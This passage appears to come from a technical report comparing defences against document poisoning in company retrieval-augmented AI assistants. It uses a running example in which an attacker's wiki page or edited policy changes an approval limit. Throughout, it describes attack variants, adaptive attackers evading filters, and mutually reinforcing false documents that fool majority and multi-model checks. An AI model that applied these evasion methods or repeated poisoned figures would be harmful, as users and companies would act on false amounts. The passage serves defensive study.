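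Commercial products make the same comparison. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* defines a grounded response as one that stays close to its sources and avoids speculation. The developer supplies the answer and the source texts, and the service reports what the sources don't support. It has a fast mode, a mode that explains its verdicts, and settings for question answering and summaries, but it officially supports only English. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety* lists this check separately from a product that scans documents for injected instructions, so a company that has bought the first doesn't automatically have the second. Neither looks for false figures in a document. Google sells a similar feature in Vertex AI, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*. The article also notes Microsoft's caution that its tool aligns answers with their sources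 but cannot guarantee that they are accurate.

Microsoft's service can also correct an answer to match the supplied source. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, an answer gives a product's version as 2.1, the source gives it as 2.2, and the service changes the answer to 2.2. If the source were the attacker's wiki page and the answer correctly gave the limit as $20,000, the same procedure would change it to $60,000.

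## Checking where the supporting documents came from

The support check treats every document alike, so it passes variants A and D of the running example, in which a document gives the attacker's figure. To catch these variants, a checker can repeat the support check using only documents whose provenance gives reason to trust them.

Few researchers have worked on checking where supporting documents came from. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts 64 papers mainly about attacks and four mainly about the integrity and provenance of the stored documents. Two of those four trace an attack after it has succeeded.

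### Labelling the documents

Each document needs labels for its author, the people who can edit it, its approval status and its version. Write access matters more than authorship. For example, if the finance director writes a page that every employee can edit, the page deserves no more trust than the least trustworthy employee.

Source labels should come from the file store's access records, because an attacker can type any name into a document's author field. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, assume that the attacker controls every field a document declares about itself, and exclude those fields from their scoring. The labels also have to stay with the text when it is indexed. When the system splits a policy into passages, each passage should carry the policy's identifier and version number, or the checker can't tell which version the model read.

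Documents written with the assistant's help should also inherit the lowest trust label among their sources until someone reviews them, because Måløy's attack on Copilot for Word put altered figures into a trusted employee's own file.

### Support from trusted documents only

Let $T$ be the set of trusted documents and $\phi(d, s_i)$ the judge from the previous section, which returns 1 if document $d$ supports claim $s_i$. The claim has trusted support if

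$$\max_{d \in T} \phi(d, s_i) = 1$$

that is, if at least one trusted document supports it without help from the others. $T$ should cover the whole collection, with its own search, because the attacker's documents may have pushed the genuine policy out of the retrieved set.

The checker should treat a claim as unconfirmed if only low-trust documents support it. If the claim states an amount, a deadline or an approval rule, the system should withhold it or send it to a reviewer. If the claim is background information, the system can show it with a note that the only source is an informal page.

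In the running example, suppose the contract, the policy and the FAQ are trusted and the wiki page is not. The table compares three ways of using provenance, again assuming the judge makes no mistakes.

| Answer | Is the cited document trusted? | Does a trusted document support every claim? | Does an approved version support every claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A: $60,000, citing the attacker's page | No | No | No |
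| B: $60,000, citing the genuine policy | Yes | No | No |
| C: approval rule left out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D: $60,000, citing the edited policy | Yes | Yes | No |

Checking only where the cited document came from catches variant A but misses variant B. To catch variant B, the checker also has to read the policy and find that the figure in it is $20,000.

Variant D passes until the checker consults the version history. The last version that finance approved gives $20,000, and an ordinary file comparison would show the changed figure. This check works only if editing and approving are separate rights, because an attacker who can do both can approve the false version.

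Requiring a trusted source also flags some true claims, because a lot of true information exists only in informal places. A project wiki may be the only record of a supplier's new contact, and meeting notes may contain a decision weeks before anyone updates the policy. These flags add up across an answer in the same way as the judge's false alarms. If 10% of true claims have no trusted source, a clean answer with three strictly checked claims has a 27% chance of being flagged. Nobody has published the share of true claims without a trusted source for a real company's documents, so a company has to measure it on its own questions. Asking document owners to approve the informal pages that staff rely on would lower this share.

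### Signatures, and what they leave open

A digital signature lets software verify which key holder published a file and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show whether the contents are true. *Beyond the Document* (2026) likewise distinguishes authenticating a statement from establishing the facts behind it.

In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) describe a stricter arrangement for devices that receive their documents in signed packages. One key is enough to add text, but changing existing text takes signatures from several editors. A public log and a version number that can only increase stop anyone from quietly restoring an old package. The checks rejected all twelve attacks that the researchers tried on the update process. For a company, the useful part is the rule requiring several editors, because a single compromised account could no longer produce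 variant D. The rule wouldn't stop false text that the required editors approve. In the same researchers' earlier work, a validly signed package with poisoned contents passed every check.

A document's signature does not protect its entry in the search index. Someone who can write to the index can change the numbers stored for a passage without altering the text or its signature, which makes the search return the wrong passages. In a test on a small offline device running Qwen2.5-3B, this attack cut the share of correct answers from 75% to 39%, even though the device recomputed the numbers and accepted only close matches. The attacker needs more access than an employee editing a wiki has, and a company can remove much of the risk by building the index itself from the approved text and restricting who can write to it.

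### RAGShield

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) describes a provenance system designed for US government agencies, where a wrong figure in an answer about tax or benefits costs a citizen money. The work has two versions, and the second largely responds to a weakness in the first.

The first, from April 2026, requires a signed attestation for each document and sorts sources into trust tiers. A detector then compares the documents' embeddings, the lists of numbers the system uses for search, to look for contradictions. Patil tested it on 500 passages with 63 attack documents and 200 questions. With signatures alone, attackers with insider credentials succeeded 8% to 11% of the time. Insiders who replaced an existing document succeeded 17.5% of the time.

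Patil proposed hash pinning for such replacements but didn't test it. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's exact contents, so changing one digit changes the fingerprint. The system stores the fingerprint of the approved version and rejects any file that doesn't match. In variant D, this would detect the edit to the policy as long as the attacker can't also update the stored fingerprint. The system would also reject legitimate edits, so someone has to approve each new version.

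The second version explains why embeddings are a poor way to find altered figures. Changing a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000 left the two passages with a cosine similarity of 0.9998, where 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. Across 174 altered passages, the average was 0.9989 with one embedding model and 0.9979 with another, and the size of the change in dollars made no visible difference. Patil offers a proof based on averaging. If a passage has $n$ tokens (words or parts of words) and the edit changes $t$ of them, then

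$$\lVert \eta(d') - \eta(d) \rVert \le \frac{t}{n} B$$

where $\eta$ is the embedding, $d$ and $d'$ are the passage before and after the edit, and $B$ is the largest change in any one token's representation. The proof assumes that the other tokens' representations stay fixed. In modern embedding models they don't, because each token's representation depends on its neighbours, so the measurements are better evidence than the proof.

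The new detector therefore compares the figures themselves. It extracts each amount together with what it refers to, for example "standard deduction, single filer, 15,000, dollars", and stores it in a registry. It then calculates the share of other sources that give the same value for the same item. The figure counts as verified if more than 80% agree, suspicious if none agree, and disputed if the share is in between. If only one other source mentions the item, its disagreement is enough to make the figure suspicious. If no other source mentions the item, the figure is unverified.

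Patil tested this on 2,742 passages from five US tax agency publications, with 430 altered figures. In the results, "attack success" means the altered passage got past the defence, whether or not a model then repeated the figure.

| Defence | Altered passages that got past |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Embedding comparison | 81.6% |
| RAGShield, second version | 0% |

The perfect score depends on how Patil chose the attacks. Every altered figure came from an item that appeared in at least two passages, so the registry always had something to compare it with. In variant D, no other document repeats the approval limit, so the detector would label the false figure unverified. In variant A, the wiki gives $60,000 and the policy gives $20,000, so the detector would count both figures as suspicious, and only the trust labels could be used to choose between them.

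Detection fell to 69.1% against an adaptive attacker, who knows how the check works. In all 43 successful evasions, the extractor failed to recognise the false figure. Patil argues that such figures would also be harder for a model to repeat. This is plausible, but the only test with a model put just eight questions to TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. TinyLlama gave the false figure for all eight without the defence and the correct one for seven with it.

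The detector's false-positive rate was 0% on 100 passages, but these were general encyclopedia passages without government figures, so it had nothing to compare. Its false-positive rate on the tax publications is unknown. Examples and worksheets there can legitimately show different amounts, which the detector might wrongly flag.

RAGShield also has a calendar of expected changes. US tax amounts normally change on 1 January after an autumn announcement, so a change in June is suspect. Patil tested the calendar on only eight cases. A company could apply the same check to an approval limit that it reviews once a year. The calendar is the only part of the second version that could catch variant D without a second source.

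### Reducing the weight of doubtful documents

A system can also use trust labels before the model writes its answer. The crudest way is to drop low-trust documents, which loses any true information they contain. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps every document but reduces the model's attention to the doubtful ones.

A language model has many attention heads, components that decide how much each word draws on every earlier word. CrAM rescales the documents' credibility scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1:

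$$\bar{s}_i = \frac{s_i - \min(S)}{\max(S) - \min(S)}$$

Deng and colleagues' method multiplies the attention on each word by its document's rescaled score, then adjusts the weights so that they again sum to one. It does this only in selected attention heads, which they chose by taking 100 questions with a known false document and measuring how much less likely the wrong answer became when each head ignored that document. Applying the change to every head worked less well, and accuracy with Llama3-8B fell from 36.9% to 22.4%.

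Each model received four genuine documents and one false one. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions. "Ideal" scores mark every document correctly as genuine or false, while the other scores are GPT-3.5's estimates from reading the text.

| Model | Genuine documents only | False document added, no defence | Low scorers dropped, GPT-3.5 scores | CrAM, GPT-3.5 scores | CrAM, ideal scores |
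|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 27.6 | 10.5 | 21.6 | 23.1 | 29.1 |
| Llama2-13B | 28.9 | 11.9 | 23.7 | 25.1 | 33.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 33.1 | 16.0 | 26.6 | 30.7 | 36.9 |

With ideal scores, CrAM did better than the models did when given no false documents. Deng and colleagues suspect that the false texts helped by mentioning the correct answer in order to deny it. With estimated scores, CrAM beat dropping documents by only 1.4 to 4.1 points, so the quality of the scores mattered more than how the system used them. Recorded provenance could give better scores than a model can estimate from the prose, but no provenance record is as accurate as the ideal scores, which come from knowing which document is false.

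The rescaling can also penalize sound company documents. If three sound documents score 8, 9 and 10, the one with 8 gets a weight of zero in the selected heads, as a forgery would. CrAM also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model don't have. They could write the scores into the prompt instead. With ideal scores, this raised Llama3-8B from 16.0% to 29.9%, but the other two models by less than two points.

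### Separating raw text from extracted claims

A model that notices a contradiction may still repeat the false statement. In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) told DeepSeek-Chat to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious text. It still endorsed the attacker's claim on 24% of questions, compared with 34% without the instruction. Their remedy is to keep the model that writes the answer from reading the documents.

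Cordon-MAS divides the work among four roles. An extractor reads the documents and reduces each to short factual claims with their sources. An auditor, which receives only these claims, gives each one a risk score. A gate checks whether the surviving claims are enough to answer the question, and a writer composes the answer from them. Extraction should remove persuasive wording and instructions hidden in a document, since only the claims move on.

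The risk score of a claim $c_i$ is

$$R(c_i) = I(c_i)\,(1 - S(c_i))$$

where $S$ is the share of comparable claims from other documents that agree with it, and $I$ is how much the answer changes when the auditor leaves the claim out. The auditor rejects claims that score above 0.65, meaning those with a lot of influence and little independent support.

Across five public datasets, the attack succeeded on 2.1% of questions with Cordon-MAS and 27.5% without it, both on DeepSeek-Chat. The result varied between samples, ranging from 2.0% to 26.5% on one dataset of scientific claims. But with Cordon-MAS, the system answered only 60% of questions when no attack was present. Its answers were more often correct than the undefended system's, but it answered fewer questions correctly overall, about 49% against 53%.

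The refusals are consistent with the formula, since a true figure that appears in only one document has $S = 0$, just like a false one, and many company rules appear in only one document. The audit may also accept altered figures. Yu and colleagues measure $I$ by comparing embeddings of the answers, and Patil's results suggest that answers with $20,000 and $60,000 would have almost the same embeddings, so the false figure would score as harmless. Neither team tested this combination.

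Agreement among the attacker's own documents is a more serious weakness. When several false documents supported one another, 70.3% of their claims passed the audit and 63.3% got through the whole system. When all five retrieved documents agreed on a false claim presented as a correction, the attack succeeded on 26% of the scientific questions, down from 62% without the defence. Yu and colleagues conclude that the auditor needs evidence from outside the retrieved text, such as provenance. A company could have the auditor count support only from documents stored where the attacker has no write access.

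### Screening the text itself

Where provenance records are missing, a company may try to recognise a malicious document from its text or from its effect on the model.

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. Garbled strings score high, and a filter can remove anything above a threshold. Fluent false prose scores about the same as fluent true prose. Kumar and Sahaym set a GPT-2 filter to remove about 1% of clean text, and it missed every one of the original PoisonedRAG passages for Natural Questions. On medical passages that they had generated from the same attack's template, it missed only 6.2%. A filter can therefore look excellent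 on one set of attack texts and be useless on another.

They also found that researchers often test such filters on planted passages with a giveaway unrelated to the false content. The passages inserted by PoisonedRAG's released code share a surface pattern that ordinary documents lack. Removing the pattern left the false content intact, and the search still retrieved 93% of the passages. But the share missed by RAGuard, a filter that combines perplexity with similarity to the question, rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. Of 21 published evaluations of defences, eight demonstrably used passages with this pattern and five used texts with a different giveaway, such as unusual length. Twelve of the 21 gave no false-positive rate for the setting they proposed to use.

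FilterRAG, which Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues describe in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measures word overlap. A small model first answers the question from each retrieved text separately. The filter then counts how often words related to the question or that answer occur in the text, and divides by the number of different words in the text. A text written to be retrieved for one question and to push one answer tends to score high, and the filter removes any text that scores 0.2 or more.

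With GPT-4 writing the final answers on MS-MARCO, this cut the attack success rate from 82.4% to 9.0%, close to the 5.0% that the scoring method recorded with no attack. Accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 85.1% on clean documents. With LLaMA-3 writing the answers, the attack still succeeded 43.0% of the time, though the rate was already 31.0% with no attack. The threshold needs careful setting, because at 0.1 the filter removed genuine texts and GPT-4's accuracy dropped to 62.4%, while at 0.3 the attack success rate rose to 20%. Edemacu and colleagues also trained a classifier on this measure and three others. The classifier did slightly better in most cases, but they tested both methods only against PoisonedRAG.

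This filter may work poorly on company documents. A short policy clause that answers the question directly is dense in the same words, so the filter could remove the text an employee needs. If an attacker changes one digit in that clause, its density stays the same and its perplexity hardly changes. Variant D is a fluent falsehood with legitimate provenance, a category that Kumar and Sahaym exclude from the attacks they consider.

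*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) detects poisoned answers from the model's activations, the internal values it computes as it processes the prompt, rather than from the retrieved documents. The method records these activations at the last token before the answer begins. A small network trained on examples labelled correct or poisoned then gives each new answer the label of the most similar known example. On five open models, from GPT2-XL with 1.5 billion parameters to Llama2-13B, the detector caught 97.0% to 99.9% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7.0% of correct ones. It did about as well when only one of the five retrieved texts was false.

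These are the best detection figures of the three methods, but they come from tests on clear-cut cases. The poisoned examples were answers in which the model gave the attacker's response, and the others were correct answers from accurate texts. The detector classifies each answer as a whole, and Tan and colleagues don't report results for answers that mix the two. The method also needs access to the model's activations, so in practice the provider of a hosted model would have to run it. It must be trained on labelled examples of the attacks to be detected.

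The questions were also about public facts, many of which the models had probably learned in training. The activations may partly reflect a conflict between the document and what the model had already learned. A model has not learned a company's approval limit in training, so a false limit might not produce the same activations. A company would have to test the detector on its own documents.

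## Checking whether independent documents agree

Provenance labels may be missing, and they don't help when two equally trusted documents disagree. In either case, a checker can use the content instead and look for other documents that answer the same question.

Researchers developed two main procedures as defences, to remove suspect material before the model writes its answer. One compares documents for contradictions and keeps the largest group whose members don't contradict each other. The other gets a separate answer from each document and counts how many documents support each answer. A checker can also run these procedures on a finished answer, ideally after its own search of the whole collection.

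### Keeping the largest consistent group

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, designed a contradiction check for web search. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers the question from each retrieved document alone. Documents that contain no answer drop out.
2. An entailment model compares every pair of answers. If it puts the probability of a contradiction at 0.5 or more, the two documents conflict.
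3. The software builds a contradiction graph, in which each document is a point and each conflict is a line between two points. It then finds the largest set of points with no lines between them, called a maximum independent set.
4. The model answers the question again, using only the documents in that set.

If two sets are the same size, the method selects the one with the higher-ranked documents. Shen and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the best-selling smartphone in the US in 2023.

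| Document, by rank | Answer from this document alone | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | iPhone 14 | Genuine source |
| 2 | iPhone 14 | Genuine source |
| 3 | iPhone | Genuine source |
| 4 | fakePhone | Attacker |
| 5 | fakePhone | Attacker |

"iPhone" is vaguer than "iPhone 14" but doesn't contradict it, so documents 1, 2 and 3 are consistent. Documents 4 and 5 each contradict all three, which gives six conflicts. The largest consistent set is {1, 2, 3}, which has one more document than the attacker's set, {4, 5}.

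The published graph shows a harder case, in which {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5} tie. Such a tie arises if the entailment model misses the conflicts between document 5 and documents 1 and 2. The method then picks {1, 2, 3} because document 3 ranks above document 5.

The number of possible sets doubles with each extra document, but 20 documents give only about a million sets, which a computer can check in milliseconds. For larger collections, the method draws small random groups of documents, favouring high-ranked ones, and compares the groups' answers.

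With a perfect entailment model, the method removes every false document as long as fewer than half are false. The genuine documents all agree, so they form a consistent set. Any consistent set that contains a false document must leave out every genuine one, so it is smaller.

When the entailment model is imperfect, the proof requires that at most one document in five is false, and it limits how often the model can report a false conflict or miss a real one. For 15 documents, three of them false, one choice of the proof's parameters allows the model to report a conflict between two genuine answers up to about 2% of the time and to miss a conflict with a false answer up to about 25% of the time. The guarantee holds with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of documents grows, so it means little for five documents. In simulations with ten documents and somewhat higher error rates,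 false documents rarely entered the chosen set unless there were more than about three.

The version for larger collections depends heavily on the ranking, because it seldom draws low-ranked documents. In a test with 50 documents and Mistral-7B, an injected document reached the final selection on 61.4% of questions when it was ranked first, compared with 0.8% when it was ranked last. Rank is a reasonable sign of reliability on the web, where search engines have fought manipulation for two decades, but in a company's own search it measures relevance, and an attacker can easily write a relevant page. Shen and colleagues suggest that companies use the author's seniority, how often people open a document, or the date of its last update. The date would often favour the attacker, whose page may be the newest. Ranking documents by their provenance labels would be safer, with those that few people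 can edit at the top.

### Counting answers from separate documents

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, describe a method called RobustRAG that counts words instead of comparing answers for contradictions. The model again answers from each passage alone, or replies that it doesn't know. The software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer, so a passage that repeats a false name a hundred times adds only one vote. It keeps the keywords whose count is at least

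$$\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta)$$

where $n$ is the number of passages that produced an answer. For short answers, the researchers set $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 3$. The model then writes the final answer from the surviving keywords, without seeing the passages again.

The method's main advantage is its certificate, a proof that no injected passage can spoil the answer to a particular question. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages about the world's highest mountain and the attacker controls one. Of the nine genuine passages, four give "Everest", one gives "K2" and the other four give no answer.

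- If the attacker's passage gives an answer, then $n = 6$ and $\mu = 1.2$, so a keyword needs two votes. "Everest" has four and survives. "Fuji", backed only by the attacker, has one and never survives. The attacker can save "K2" by giving it a second vote.
- If the attacker's passage gives no answer, then $n = 5$ and $\mu = 1$. "Everest" and "K2" both survive.

The model can therefore receive only two keyword lists, "Everest" alone or "Everest" and "K2". The certification software runs the final step on both and certifies the question if the correct answer appears each time. The result holds even against an attacker who knows every detail of the system.

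If one fewer genuine passage gave an answer, the guarantee would fail. Counting the attacker's passage, $n$ would be 5, the threshold would fall to 1, and "Fuji" would be kept with its single vote. This threshold can remove an answer only when at least six passages give answers.

With one malicious passage in ten, the software certified 26% to 38% of short-answer questions, depending on the dataset, the method of combining answers, and the model (Mistral-7B or Llama-2-7B). It certified 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions, where it can count votes. An uncertified question isn't necessarily vulnerable. The attacks the researchers tried succeeded at most 15% of the time, compared with up to 97% on short-answer questions without the defence. The software certified no questions when five of the ten passages were malicious.

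Certification requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be genuine. A company can therefore use it to measure what share of its test questions are safe, but can't use it to certify a live answer.

The figures also apply only when the attacker adds a passage. An added passage pushes out only the lowest-ranked genuine one, whereas an in-place edit can replace the most important one. The researchers analyse edits separately.

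RobustRAG also has a version for longer answers. At each step, the model predicts the next token from each passage separately, and the software adds up the probabilities. No passage can add more than 1 to a token's total, so $k'$ malicious passages can't overturn a lead greater than $k'$. This version requires access to the model's token probabilities.

### How the two procedures compare

Shen and colleagues tested both methods with ten retrieved documents, one of them malicious. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions. "Top" and "bottom" refer to the rank of the malicious document, and the RobustRAG results are for keyword counting.

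| Model | Method | No attack | Instructions, top | Instructions, bottom | False text, top | False text, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | No defence | 56.2 | 40.0 | 13.6 | 56.4 | 41.6 |
| Mistral-7B | RobustRAG | 46.4 | 44.4 | 44.0 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Mistral-7B | ReliabilityRAG | 60.0 | 54.8 | 58.0 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No defence | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 58.6 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 58.0 | 58.8 |
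| GPT-4o-mini | ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 65.8 |

ReliabilityRAG did better than RobustRAG in every column, and it reduced performance little or not at all when there was no attack. The difference was larger on short biographies, where keyword counting loses most of the content. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, a language model judging the biographies gave ReliabilityRAG 80 out of 100 and RobustRAG 61.

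The methods helped most against injected instructions. A single false text among ten did much less harm even without the methods, so the test provides less evidence of how well they protect against it.

Another experiment suggests that only part of the benefit comes from finding contradictions. Shen and colleagues reversed some of the entailment model's outputs at random. With half reversed, the graph contains no information about which documents conflict. Mistral-7B still answered 51% of questions correctly on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, when the bottom-ranked document contained injected instructions. It answered 60% correctly with the unaltered outputs and 12% with no defence. Much of the protection probably came from using fewer and higher-ranked documents.

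ReliabilityRAG also tests an adaptive attacker, whose document promotes the false answer without clearly contradicting the true one. In the top position, this document entered the final selection on 72.4% of questions, up from 61.4%. Accuracy did not fall, because the milder document was also less persuasive. The paper does not test a document that misleads the model only when read together with others. Both procedures check each document alone, so they would miss this one, and ReliabilityRAG could then pass it to the model with the rest.

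### Looking for a majority among embeddings

Two methods from 2026 identify the majority by comparing embeddings or a model's internal values instead of written answers. This avoids generating an answer from every document, but it depends on stronger assumptions about what false documents look like.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, form every possible group of $n$ texts from the $K$ retrieved ones and turn each group into a list of numbers. They treat each list as a point in space and find the smallest ball that contains more than half of the points. The group at its centre supplies the content for the answer. If $\varepsilon$ of the texts are false, the method requires

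$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}$$

which means that more than half of the groups contain no false text. Ten texts form 45 pairs. With two false texts, 28 pairs are clean, which is a majority. With three, only 21 are clean, which isn't. The condition is therefore stricter than an ordinary majority, which would allow four false texts in ten.

On MS-MARCO with 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, the attack succeeded 1% of the time and accuracy was 71%. PRA-RAG also has a proof that limits how far the attacker can move the chosen embedding, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. This matters for company figures because, in Patil's measurements, changing an amount in a passage left its embedding almost unchanged. The embedding of a passage with $60,000 would therefore be close to that of the genuine passage and could easily fall inside the ball.

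Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, use a separate open model to measure how each document affects the model's internal state. If $h_0$ is the state after reading the question alone and $h_i$ the state after reading the question with document $i$, the document's effect is

$$\delta_i = h_i - h_0$$

The method subtracts what all the documents have in common, such as the topic, and finds the centre of what remains. It uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others, because a minority of extreme values can't move it far. It then removes documents that lie too far from this centre or from their nearest neighbours.

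The guarantee for Quan and colleagues' defense holds only if fewer than half of the documents are false, the genuine ones lie close together, and every false one lies at a distance from every genuine one. Quan and colleagues note that a document can be factually wrong without meeting the last condition. The defense kept its advantage against three adaptive attacks, but those attackers couldn't query the separate model.

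The method also keeps at most half of the retrieved documents (rounded up), even when none are false. This does little harm when ten web pages all name the same band, but in a company, the discarded half may include the only contract that contains the answer.

A simpler alternative is to compare a set of retrieved documents with sets known to be clean. In *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems*, Levi (2026) had Llama-3.1 8B summarise clean and attacked sets, then looked for summaries that differed statistically from the clean ones. The test missed about 19.5% of the attacked sets, and Levi did not measure how often it flags clean ones. The test also needs about ten clean sets on the same question, which a company would rarely have.

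### The running example: one document against one

To apply these procedures to the running example, the checker should first split the employee's question in two. Xiang and colleagues designed RobustRAG for questions that one passage can answer, and no single document here contains both the due date and the approval limit. Asked separately, the four documents give these answers:

| Document | When is the invoice due? | Above what amount must finance approve? |
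|---|---|---|
| D1, contract | 45 days | No answer |
| D2, policy | No answer | $20,000 |
| D3, attacker's wiki page | No answer | $60,000 |
| D4, FAQ | No answer | No answer |

The two limits have one document each, so the result depends on the rule:

| Rule | Due date | Approval limit |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG's usual threshold | 45 days | Both figures survive |
| At least two documents must agree | Nothing survives | Nothing survives |
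| Largest consistent set | 45 days | The figure from the higher-ranked document |

With so few answers, RobustRAG's threshold is below 1, so it removes no keywords. The model then has to choose between $20,000 and $60,000 from a list of keywords that doesn't show which figure came from the policy.

Requiring two documents to agree removes the attacker's figure, but it also removes the correct limit and the correct due date. The due date fails only because no second document repeats it, even though no document contradicts it.

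The largest consistent set handles the due date better because an answer only has to be free of contradictions. But the result for the limit depends entirely on the ranking, and the attacker wins if the wiki page ranks above the policy. If the attacker adds a second page with $60,000, the method selects that figure regardless of rank. The two-document rule would then keep only the attacker's figure.

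In variant D, nothing contradicts the $60,000 in the edited policy. The two-document rule would reject that figure, but it would also reject the genuine due date for the same reason.

A checker can report that the documents disagree about the limit, without choosing which is right, and that the due date has one source and no conflict. In variants A, B and C, this would point a reviewer to the right problem, unlike a rule that silently drops everything with one vote.

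### How often one document still succeeds

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, measured how well isolation works against a single injected document. Their October 2026 attack gets the model to accept the false answer as an update of the true one. They retrieved five documents per question, used Llama-3.1-8B, and ran the same attack documents with and without a defence modelled on RobustRAG. Each figure in the table is the attack success rate over 100 questions.

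| Attack, one document | Natural Questions: none / isolation | HotpotQA: none / isolation | MS-MARCO: none / isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 82% / 43% | 82% / 39% | 40% / 20% |
| PoisonedRAG | 34% / 25% | 33% / 27% | 14% / 18% |
| Injected instructions | 49% / 33% | 56% / 35% | 48% / 12% |

Isolation roughly halved the success of the new attack but did little against PoisonedRAG. On MS-MARCO, PoisonedRAG's success rate was slightly higher with the defence than without it, although the difference was only four questions and may be chance.

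The new attack still succeeded 20% to 43% of the time against the defense, compared with a maximum of 15% in Xiang and colleagues' own tests. The number of documents may be part of the reason. Five documents can give at most five answers, so under RobustRAG's usual settings the threshold never exceeds 1 and the attacker's single vote always meets it. The attack is also newer and was scored differently. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how many clean questions the defended system answered correctly, so it is unknown how much, if at all, the defense reduces accuracy on those questions.

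### Facts that only one document records

All the majority methods need several documents with the right answer, which is uncommon even on the web. Shen and colleagues found that, on average, the correct answer appeared word for word in 31% of the pages Google returned for Natural Questions, 26% for RealtimeQA and 19% for TriviaQA. These figures exclude pages that phrase the answer differently, but the questions are also about well-known public facts.

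To test attacks with several false documents, Shen and colleagues replaced pages that lacked the answer with GPT-4o rewrites of pages that contained it. When four of the ten documents were malicious, ReliabilityRAG on Mistral-7B answered about 52% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly, and RobustRAG about 26%. Both results come from a collection in which every genuine document states the answer.

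None of these studies measured how often a company's documents repeat the same fact, but there are reasons to expect less repetition than on the web. A supplier's payment terms may appear only in the contract. Companies also deliberately avoid repeating figures, because every copy needs an update when the figure changes. The FAQ in the running example links to the policy instead of quoting it for this reason. This keeps the collection tidier but leaves less evidence for an agreement check.

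Requiring a second source is more likely to reject a true claim when an answer contains more claims, as with the judge's false alarms. If 30% of a company's true claims appear in only one document, the rule would reject at least one true claim in about 66% of clean three-claim answers. A company can estimate its own rate by sampling questions with known answers and counting the separately written documents that state each answer.

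A better rule is to accept most claims if nothing contradicts them and to require a second source only for the few that could do serious harm if wrong. The second source can be a record in another system. For example, the accounting system may hold a supplier's payment term, and the purchasing system may enforce an approval limit. Different people usually maintain those records, and someone who can edit the wiki often can't change them.

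### Copies are not independent sources

Counting files overstates the evidence when some files copy others. Suppose a company's purchasing policy, a PDF of it and training slides that quote it all give the same figure. If the figure was wrong when it was copied, it is wrong in all three, so their agreement shows only that the policy gave that figure at the time.

The same applies to false information. If an assistant uses the attacker's wiki page to draft two reports and a presentation, the collection then holds four files that give the $60,000 figure. Måløy's attack on Copilot for Word produced this kind of spread. A checker that counts files would count four for the false figure and one for the genuine policy.

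The checker should therefore count origins. If $o(d)$ is the origin of document $d$, the support for a value $v$ is

$$\mathrm{support}(v) = \left|\{\,o(d) : d \text{ gives } v\,\}\right|$$

The policy, the PDF and the slides share one origin, and the wiki page and everything drafted from it share another. Counting origins again gives at most one against one, which is more accurate than counting documents as four against one or three against one.

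Finding a document's origin is difficult when its text has changed. Software can easily remove exact duplicates, but *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) points out that this removed none of the PoisonedRAG texts, because a language model had written each one separately. Records of which files an assistant used for a draft would help, as would links and quotations inside the documents. Without such records, a cautious checker can group documents by write access, counting two pages that the same employee could have changed as one source, however different they look.

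A copy can still help detect an edit. If the training slides quoted the limit before the attacker changed the policy, they still show $20,000. In variant D, that would be the only contradiction in the collection. The slides show that the policy once gave a different limit, although they don't prove that $20,000 is correct. A reviewer can then look up when the policy changed and who changed it.

### Several models reading the same documents

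Asking several models the same question adds little confirmation when they fail for a common reason. If three models each gave the same wrong answer 20% of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would give it on only $0.2^3 = 0.8\%$ of questions. If one false document misled all three on the same questions, the figure would be 20%.

Mohanty and colleagues tested a system with three layers of defence. One layer screens documents when they enter the collection, another reorders the retrieved documents by trust, and a third compares answers from a Claude, a Mistral and a Llama model. All three models read the same retrieved documents.

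The system cut the attack success rate from 79% to 1% against the original PoisonedRAG texts on the full Natural Questions collection. The researchers then tested an adaptive attacker, who left the false claims unchanged but got all 500 test documents past the screening layer. The other two layers gave no protection. The attack succeeded on 62% of questions with the defence and 56% without it. On HotpotQA, the rates were 85% and 86%.

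Agreement between the models was misleading in these tests. It reached 0.96 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, while the attack success rate approached 99%. As false documents made up more of the retrieved set, the models agreed more because they were all given the same false statement. A system that showed employees the level of agreement as a confidence score would have shown its highest scores for wrong answers.

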